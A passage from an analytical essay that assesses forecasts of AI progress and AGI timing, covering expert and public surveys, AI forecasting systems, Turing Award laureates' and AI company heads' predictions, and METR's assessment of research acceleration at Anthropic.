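The other forecast was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left, that was already above the public's forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'.

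We should be careful about what these examples prove, because only forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong early. If experts predict 33% by 2030, a model can pass that figure in 2026, but if the true figure for 2030 turns out to be 20%, nobody will know until 2030. Any list of LEAP forecasts that events have already settled will therefore make the experts look too cautious. Old predictions of human-level AI have the opposite problem, because only the optimistic ones could be proved wrong before it arrived.

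Accuracy scores for the whole panel would largely solve this, as long as they covered every question that came due, not only those settled early. The institute doesn't appear to have published any yet. It has said it wants to identify the members who were most accurate on questions such as the programming one and see what they believe about other topics. Until it does, LEAP is a good record of what prominent experts expect, but it provides little evidence about which of them to believe.

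### A share of votes reported as a probability

In LEAP's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses the best human workers, writes novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize and reduces years of research to months or less. The experts' figure for that scenario was 23%. It became the survey's most quoted result, but it was reported as the chance of rapid progress by 2030 rather than the share of panellists expected to choose that scenario.

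A share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, should answer 25% while believing that the chance of rapid progress is zero. Another might see a 20% chance of rapid progress and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The best answer is then the average share:

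0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

Nobody can work out the underlying probabilities from the published figure. Two readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording doesn't fix the data, because nobody knows how many people understood the question. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it.

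The institute chose the awkward design of asking experts to predict a vote because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, and a vote gives it a definite result for scoring and rewarding the forecasts. The critics suggested asking for both a plain probability, to find out what experts believe, and a prediction of the vote, for scoring.

One of them also objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It includes AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, although a researcher at the institute replied that "best match" covered them. The same researcher said a few panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. If experts disagree about what AI can do now, that accounts for some of their apparent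 disagreement about the future.

The AGI question from spring 2026 also depends on what panellists will say, but it doesn't have the same defect. The experts gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree AGI exists. That is a yes-or-no event, so the 80% is a real probability, though it includes the chance that the panel will judge wrongly. If members are slow to accept that AGI has arrived, they will agree some time after its arrival.

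### The AI Digest survey and an earlier contest

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the year ahead. All the questions came due at the end of 2025, so the results aren't skewed towards early surprises, as LEAP's are. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through social media or the newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as defined in the AI Impacts surveys, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks.

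| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

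The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The others look less accurate when judged by gains rather than final scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents expected a gain of about 16 percentage points and models gained 9. On Cybench, they expected 27 points and models gained 47. Some respondents may have started from older scores, because the organisers updated these several weeks after the survey opened. Still, this group was much more accurate than the participants in the 2022 tournament, perhaps because its members followed the field closely and had to predict only one year ahead.

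Respondents predicted revenue and public opinion less accurately than benchmark results. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, but this explains only some of the error. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, and tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

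The third set of questions was about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, and the outcomes depended on one company's judgement of its own products.

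People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One explanation is that the groups disagree more about what the scores mean than about how fast they will rise. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, as an example of this. Benchmark contests can't settle that disagreement, because a person can expect models to pass every programming test and still doubt that they will soon be able to run a research project, which involves many tasks at once and has no clear score.

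The comparison is also limited because nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so very few can have been firm sceptics about scaling. It compares optimists with somewhat more moderate optimists. Even so, this unusually optimistic group badly underestimated revenue, so optimism about AGI doesn't always go with exaggerated forecasts of AI's commercial success.

An earlier contest produced almost the opposite pattern. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were perhaps slightly too high. The combined forecast beat a maximally uncertain guess on about 70% of the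 questions, but did worse than Metaculus forecasts usually do. Prieto doubts that some of the measures had much to do with AI, since they included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Across the contests, the most consistent finding is that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, while their errors about AI's effects in the world went in both directions.

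### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026 AI systems became a serious alternative to human forecasters on short-range questions. They use the same language models as chatbots, usually with extra software that searches for news, breaks a question into parts and combines the answers of several models. The Forecasting Research Institute compares such systems with superforecasters on a continuing test called ForecastBench. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

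Failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality, and the human data were old. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated statistically how the forecasters would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

The institute's test combines two kinds of question. Computers generate the first kind from data such as share prices and economic statistics, where an AI system can check far more history than a person can. The second kind comes from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the institute considers it a better test of judgement. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, noting that the market questions include whether one footballer will score more World Cup goals than another. It also questions whether the leading systems are forecasting or mostly repeating the market's price. Good Judgment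 sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection has some independent support. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which the AI systems can't see the humans' forecasts. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. On Metaculus's scoring rule, the AI team finished 1.25 points behind the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, it had finished 20 points behind. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

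On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the companies that build these systems, advises against reading too much into such wins, which he compares to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). His caution deserves some weight because it runs against his own stake in the systems' success.

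Forecasting AGI would be harder for these systems than any of the contests has been. The typical contest question resolves within months. Many useful questions about AGI are also conditional, such as whether it will arrive by 2035 if computing power keeps growing at its present rate. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

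Language models' forecasts may also add less evidence than their accuracy suggests. The models learn from text that includes the surveys, interviews and arguments that human forecasters use. If a model gives a date for AGI close to the published ones, it may largely be repeating them, in which case Goldman's rule about followers applies and its agreement adds little. Systems built on the same few models would also share those models' errors.

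It could help to test AI systems on past forecasting questions, including those from 2022 about AI benchmarks, while giving them only the information available when the questions were asked. People can't take the same test because they can't forget what has happened since. The test is fair only if the underlying model's training also stopped before the questions were asked, since otherwise the model may already have learned the answers.

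## What Turing Award laureates have predicted

Too few of the most famous researchers answer surveys to score them as a group, so their predictions have to be gathered from lectures, essays and interviews. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives the Turing Award for contributions "of lasting and major technical importance" (University of Illinois, *Turing Award*), and each nomination has to rest on one outstanding technical achievement (University of Guelph). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award, and ACM (2019) credited them with making deep neural networks a critical part of computing. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto received the 2024 award for reinforcement learning, which ACM (2025) describes as learning to behave more successfully from a reward signal.

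These achievements do involve a kind of forecast. When Hinton began, most AI researchers thought that a neural network with random connections could never learn anything complicated, as he recalled in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). He, Bengio and LeCun worked on neural networks anyway and turned out to be right, which is a good reason to listen to them about what such networks can learn. But ACM chose them after their method had worked, and it gave no award to researchers who persisted just as stubbornly with methods that failed. The three also backed the same method, so their success is closer to one correct prediction than to three.

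### Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky

Minsky won the award in 1969, and Simon shared it with Allen Newell in 1975. Before winning, both had made the forecasts that critics of AI remember them for.

In a 1957 talk written with Newell, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist (2020) reprints. A computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. The chess prediction came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year later, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology"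 and said he would make them again. Someone grading only the direction of the predictions might agree, but his dates were too unreliable to plan around.

Simon's most quoted forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work and face-to-face services. But people would have a comparative advantage in the work they do *relatively* well even if machines could do every job. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980 was wrong on either reading.

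Minsky said in 1961, aged 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, before that happened, but his prediction is hard to call wrong because he said "may". In 1967 he wrote, more boldly, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

A third quotation probably shouldn't be counted among Minsky's predictions. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found other serious errors in the article. Minsky later endorsed a remark by John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine might take four to 400 years.

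Other scientists of the time were more cautious. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected computers to take more than 50 years to reach adult human-level intelligence. They were right, since computers had not reached it by 2022. A reader who trusted the two most prominent optimists over the wider field would have been misled about the date.

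### Geoffrey Hinton

In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. In the longer quotation in The New Republic, he added that it might take ten. Those ten years are over or nearly over, and hospitals still want radiologists, as Lohr (2025) reported from the Mayo Clinic in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. The clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

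Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* summarises the exchange). He was franker in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, an interview from June 2026. He said that the radiologist's time makes up much of the cost of a scan, so when AI speeds up reading, scans become cheaper and hospitals do more of them. He also admitted that he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job that consisted only of reading scans.

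This is an example of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Hinton was right that neural networks would become good at reading images, but he was wrong about what would happen to the job, and most definitions of AGI are about jobs. He has since made a similar prediction about call centres, without giving a date. He expects AI to replace everyone there because cheaper service won't create much more demand. The interviewer objected that AI takes the simple calls and leaves staff more time for the difficult ones.

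Hinton's fellow laureates Sutton and Bengio apparently saw nothing wrong with his radiology claim. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that both were on stage and did not push back. According to The Decoder, the video shows Sutton nodding. The nod is a small sign that the laureates' errors may not be independent, though it is not a considered forecast.

Hinton long expected AGI to take 30 to 50 years or more. He changed his mind in the spring of 2023, around the time he left Google, and has since given several ranges for when it will arrive.

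| Date | Hinton's forecast of AI smarter than people | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028–2043 |
| April 2025 | 4 to 19 years | 2029–2044 |
| January 2026 | Probably in the next few decades | None given |
| November 2026 | 3 to 10 years | 2029–2036 |

PPC Land described the April 2025 range as a significant acceleration, but its dates were one year later than those of the 2023 range. The January statement, reported by Goldberg (2026), is vaguer than either. Only the November range is clearly earlier, and its lower end is doubtful. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) takes it from an American television interview. In NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), which covers other remarks he made that week, Hinton recalls only that he thought it possible within ten years. The article attributes a three-year figure to the AI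 safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was discussing the risk of people losing control of AI. The safest conclusion is that Hinton now thinks ten years or less is quite possible.

He has not said what would settle the matter. In an interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he said superintelligence "means smarter than people", which he considers "a very clear meaning". Anyone judging this would still need to know which tasks to test and which people to compare it with.

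Hinton's argument for further progress is more precise than his dates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports it from a talk in New York. The Go program AlphaGo began by imitating expert moves, then far surpassed people by learning from games it generated itself. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar with their beliefs. A model could reason from several of its beliefs to a new conclusion, find that the conclusion contradicts another belief, and change its parameters to remove the conflict. This would need no new text, so running out of human writing would not stop progress. He expects AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade.

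Mathematics is the best case for this argument, because a computer can check each proof. In other subjects, a contradiction between a model's answers shows that one of them is false, but not which one. A model's answers about medicine or management could be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and somebody would have to run the trial or try the plan to find out. The argument therefore supports a prediction of fast progress in mathematics and programming better than it supports a prediction of AGI.

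Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023 and made his most alarming forecasts after he left. He has a book coming out and a public role as a critic of the industry. He benefits on both counts if people think superintelligence is near, but he has much less at stake than a company head does.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio is the only one of the four to have published a confidence interval. In 2023 he gave a range of 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. *Timelines to AGI*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, converts this to 2028–2043. The page is not fully reliable, since it gives Hinton's range as 2028–2053, ten years longer than the one he stated in May 2023. Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away.

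He gave an interval, so his forecast can be scored, which few academics have been willing to risk. If he split the remaining 10% equally between earlier and later dates, he gave human-level AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2043. If it hasn't arrived by then, his Brier score on that question would be 0.90.

In 2025 Bengio pointed to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI models complete with 50% success, which had been doubling roughly every seven months. Early that year the best models managed tasks of about an hour. Reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take 7.4 more doublings, or a little over four years, so the trend would reach month-long tasks in 2029. This assumes that the trend continues and that success on tidy software tasks carries over to other work. Bengio argued before ChatGPT that neural networks needed new methods for slow, deliberate reasoning, so his early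 dates don't depend on scale alone being enough.

Bengio has spent his career mainly at the University of Montreal. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a donor-funded non-profit that tries to build safer kinds of AI. Donors have more reason to support it if dangerous AI is close, but he had moved his predicted dates earlier two years before he founded it. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose February 2026 edition leaves open whether progress will slow down, continue or accelerate by 2030. The report represents the views of a large panel, so it does not show that he has withdrawn his own interval.

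### Yann LeCun

LeCun has been the best-known critic of language models for years. In January 2026 he called them a dead end for superintelligence, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). In his latest reported remarks, from 30 November, he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and supported this with a calculation about a four-year-old child (杨, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

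- **Text:** 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 60–90 terabytes
- **Sight:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet, which would take a person thousands of years to read, amounts to about 100 terabytes, roughly as much data as passes through a child's optic nerves.

The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than LeCun wants. If the child and the model receive similar amounts of data, the child's better understanding of physical objects must come from the kind of data or the way the child learns from it. Counting bytes also treats them all as equally useful, although one second of sight is mostly the same as the second before, while a page of text may condense years of somebody's work. LeCun could reply that this repetition is what lets a child learn how objects behave. People blind from birth are a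 stronger objection, since they reach normal intelligence without any of the 115 terabytes. They do have touch, hearing and the ability to act, which suggests that contact with the world matters more than vision.

LeCun's claim that text alone will never be enough is also narrower than the headlines. Developers now train leading models on images and on tasks with checkable results as well as text, so even if he is right, we can infer little about whether the current companies will succeed.

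Some of Yann LeCun's more specific claims have already failed. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. OpenAI's models could answer such questions by 2023. They may have done so without a general grasp of physics, but LeCun had chosen the example because he thought such models could not learn it.

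In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical argument that language models were bound to fail at long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If one token in a thousand is a fatal error, the formula gives a 37% chance that an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct, and about 0.005% for 10,000 tokens. This holds only if errors are independent and the model can never repair them. The Mythos model that METR tested in May 2026 had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about three hours. If such a task takes the model 10,000 tokens, the formula would require fewer than one fatal error in 40,000 tokens. Either models have become that reliable or, more plausibly, they correct many of their mistakes.

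A third prediction is still open. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that the current type of language model would last another three to five years, and that within five years nobody sensible would use one as the central part of an AI system. This prediction is unusually easy to check and should be settled by January 2030.

LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a system that learns how the world works from video and other observations. A language model predicts the next piece of raw data, while LeCun's design, JEPA, compresses the data into a summary that leaves out unimportant detail and makes its predictions about the summary. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. This is a real result, but it is a long way from planning a product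 launch, which supporters hope such systems will eventually do. LeCun said in October 2024 that getting all the parts to work would take years, if not a decade.

LeCun's incentives have reversed since he first made these arguments. At Meta, his doubts went against his employer's interest, although they also supported his own research programme there. He found his position politically difficult once Meta's new superintelligence group concentrated on language models, and he left in late 2025. He now has a start-up, AMI Labs, which needs investors to believe that language models aren't enough. A reader who gives less weight to company heads' statements because of their stake should do the same with LeCun's statements from 2026, and to a lesser extent with those from 2022.

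### Richard Sutton

People who believe in scaling often quote Sutton. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power always work best in the end. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods based on search and learning outperformed these programs as computers became cheaper.

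Sutton doesn't think his essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports language models. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they are the wrong starting point for general intelligence. They use enormous computing power, as the essay recommends, but they get their knowledge from human writing, which will run out. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and thinks this could become another example of the bitter lesson.

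Sutton uses "experience" to mean a cycle in which an animal or a program acts, observes the result, compares it with its prediction and adjusts. A language model in its main training predicts what a person would write next, so it learns what people *say* would happen, and nothing in the world corrects it if they were wrong. Sutton also thinks the model has no goal, and that without one, no action is better or worse than another. Developers stop changing the model's parameters after training, so it can't get permanently better at a job by doing it, as a new employee would.

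The last point is the easiest to test and probably the most serious, since Hassabis also lists continuous learning among the unsolved problems. The others have become harder to apply because developers use reinforcement learning, the field for which Sutton won his award, to train models on mathematics and programming. The model tries a solution, a computer checks whether it works, and the result changes the model's parameters. If such a model reaches AGI, Sutton could fairly say that learning from consequences was essential, and his opponents could say that starting from human text was not a dead end.

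Neither training on internet text nor trial and error has yet enabled AI systems to learn as quickly as people do. Transformer's reporter learned to drive with about 50 hours of practice. Waymo's system learns from experience in Sutton's sense, but it needs vastly more of it than a teenager does and has driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation.

Sutton believes AGI is possible. In talks during the 2010s he gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. He worked at DeepMind from 2017 to 2023 and is now a professor at the University of Alberta and a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a Dallas company trying to build AGI. He and his employer would both benefit if he turned out to be right about reinforcement learning, the field he has spent his career on.

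### How far the four disagree

| Laureate | Can language models get there? | Most recent date or range | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | They can get "hugely smarter" without much more data | Possibly within 10 years (2026) | Book and public role; left Google in 2023 |
| Bengio | Unclear, but progress may be fast enough anyway | 2028–2043, with 90% confidence (2023) | Non-profit for safer AI |
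| LeCun | No, they lack an understanding of the physical world | Years, perhaps a decade, for his own approach (2024) | Start-up building world models |
| Sutton | No, they don't learn from experience | 50% by 2040 (2010s) | Company pursuing AGI by other methods |

The laureates disagree about scaling, with Hinton on one side and LeCun and Sutton on the other, so a forecaster who trusts them still has to choose between them. They differ less on dates. If Sutton's probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, he gives human-level AI about a 40% chance by 2036, when Hinton's most recent range ends. Bengio's interval is wide enough to contain both. The ranges also come from different years and refer to different things, from human-level AI to machines smarter than people, so averaging them would produce a number that none of the four has endorsed.

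LeCun and Sutton reached similar doubts about language models from different theories, which is the sort of independence Goldman asks for. Their agreement therefore deserves more weight than agreement between two researchers from the same school would. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, and once compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. Sutton wants them to learn by acting. However, each thinks the missing ingredient is the one he has spent decades working on.

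## What the heads of AI companies have predicted

Company heads give dates much more often than the laureates do, and several of those dates have passed. The table lists their most specific predictions and the status of each in early December 2026.

| Person | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Open |
| Elon Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | Missed |
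| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single person in 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" possibly as early as 2026 | Not yet |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Partly true |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Late |
| Demis Hassabis | April 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Open |
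| Sam Altman | October 2025 | Automated research intern by September 2026, full AI researcher by March 2028 | Intern: no clear test; researcher: open |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | Open |
| Sam Altman | August 2026 | A system he considers AGI by the end of 2026 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Open |

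### Predictions that have come due

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has the worst record in the table. In April 2024 he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest person and expected it within two years. In January 2026 he said at Davos that it would come by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. He never named a test, but in April 2026 the best models could reliably do only tasks that take people about an hour and a half, so his 2024 prediction failed on any ordinary reading. He was just as early about self-driving cars, expecting in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

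Amodei's prediction about code is harder to grade because he didn't say whose code he meant. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. He was wrong about the software industry as a whole, but in October 2025 he said the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic and some other companies. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports from the company's share-sale documents that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, a year after his deadline for that figure. The two statements may use different measures. Even so, AI was not yet writing essentially all of Anthropic's code six months after the twelve-month deadline.

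Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In an October 2024 essay he defined it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026 but could take much longer. Five months later Anthropic, less cautiously, told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei says AI models still can't build their successors without human help. He said on 30 November that they could become able to do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

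A less demanding prediction of his was more accurate. In August 2023 he thought that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and this fairly describes the models of 2026.

Altman words his predictions more carefully. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents may join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output. Programmers did begin to hand whole tasks to agents, but a change in companies' output was much harder to find. The word "may" also made the prediction nearly impossible to get wrong, as it did for Minsky. His goals from October 2025 have dates, but he admitted that OpenAI might fail completely to meet them, and he set no test for the research intern. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026, which is harder than the work expected of an intern, but it is mathematics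 rather than AI research. The company says it is "making strong progress" towards the full researcher, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Altman has also claimed that OpenAI will have AGI by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away, and he will be the one to judge whether it does.

### Disagreements within the group

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave probabilities early and has kept to them, so his forecast is the easiest to score. He gave the three probabilities in the table to the blogger Alexander Kruel. In 2023 he repeated his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He repeated it again in December 2025, this time for "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can.

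Repeating the same number for so long amounts to a change of mind. If Legg's original probability rose evenly from 10% at the end of 2018 to 50% at the end of 2028, it had reached 38% by the end of 2025. AGI had not arrived by then, so his own curve left this chance of seeing it by 2028:

(50 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38) ≈ 19%

He still said 50%. Either progress in those years raised his estimate a lot, or he had grown attached to the date, or "minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

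Hassabis used to be the most cautious of those still working on language models. In April 2025, he predicted AGI between 2030 and 2035, while Amodei's company expected powerful AI around 2027. By October 2026, Hassabis had moved his prediction to 2028 or 2029. He also sets a harder test than Amodei does, requiring a discovery like general relativity, so his date would likely be later even if the two agreed about the pace of progress.

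Ilya Sutskever disagrees with the others about scaling. He was OpenAI's chief scientist while it built its first large language models, and now heads the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research". He expected current methods to keep improving, but did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Greg Brockman, who founded OpenAI with him and Altman, thinks the debate about scaling is over.

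Sutskever's view deserves extra attention because he was one of the best-known believers in scale. But his start-up has far less computing power than OpenAI or Google, so he too benefits if investors think that ideas matter more than computing power. People who have worked on the same models disagree sharply about whether scaling is enough, so inside knowledge doesn't settle the question.

### What company heads know that outsiders don't

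The most valuable thing the heads of AI companies know is how their next models perform. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reported on them in November. People outside the company couldn't tell from the public models alone whether progress had sped up across the board or, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had jumped once, at the Mythos model, and otherwise stayed steady. The unreleased models' scores ruled out the single jump.

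But this lead is only a matter of months. Seeing a model before its public release next spring helps a company head predict next year's benchmark results, but it helps much less in predicting 2030. The company also learns where its models fail by testing them on its own work, but it can't yet test the models of 2029.

Company heads also know what they plan to spend, which most companies keep private until they sell shares to the public. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anyone who thinks more computing power produces better models can use such plans to predict when the next improvements will come.

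The heads of AI companies also know how much their customers are ordering. In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. Fortune (2026) called this prophetic the following June, when Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion. The AI Digest's readers, by contrast, had badly underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2025. Amodei's success is some evidence that he knows his own business, but winning customers from a rival is different from building AGI.

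### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely check what a company head claims to have seen. One exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers studied internal benchmark scores, training records and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

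The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought the use of AI in research probably explained most of the acceleration, roughly 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

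Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR reasonably treated these answers as very weak evidence. In its own trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had also questioned an earlier survey of the same staff and suggested that a third party run such surveys instead.

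The twelvefold and twofold figures could both be true, because speeding up part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the other 45% doesn't change, the whole job goes about twice as fast:

1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

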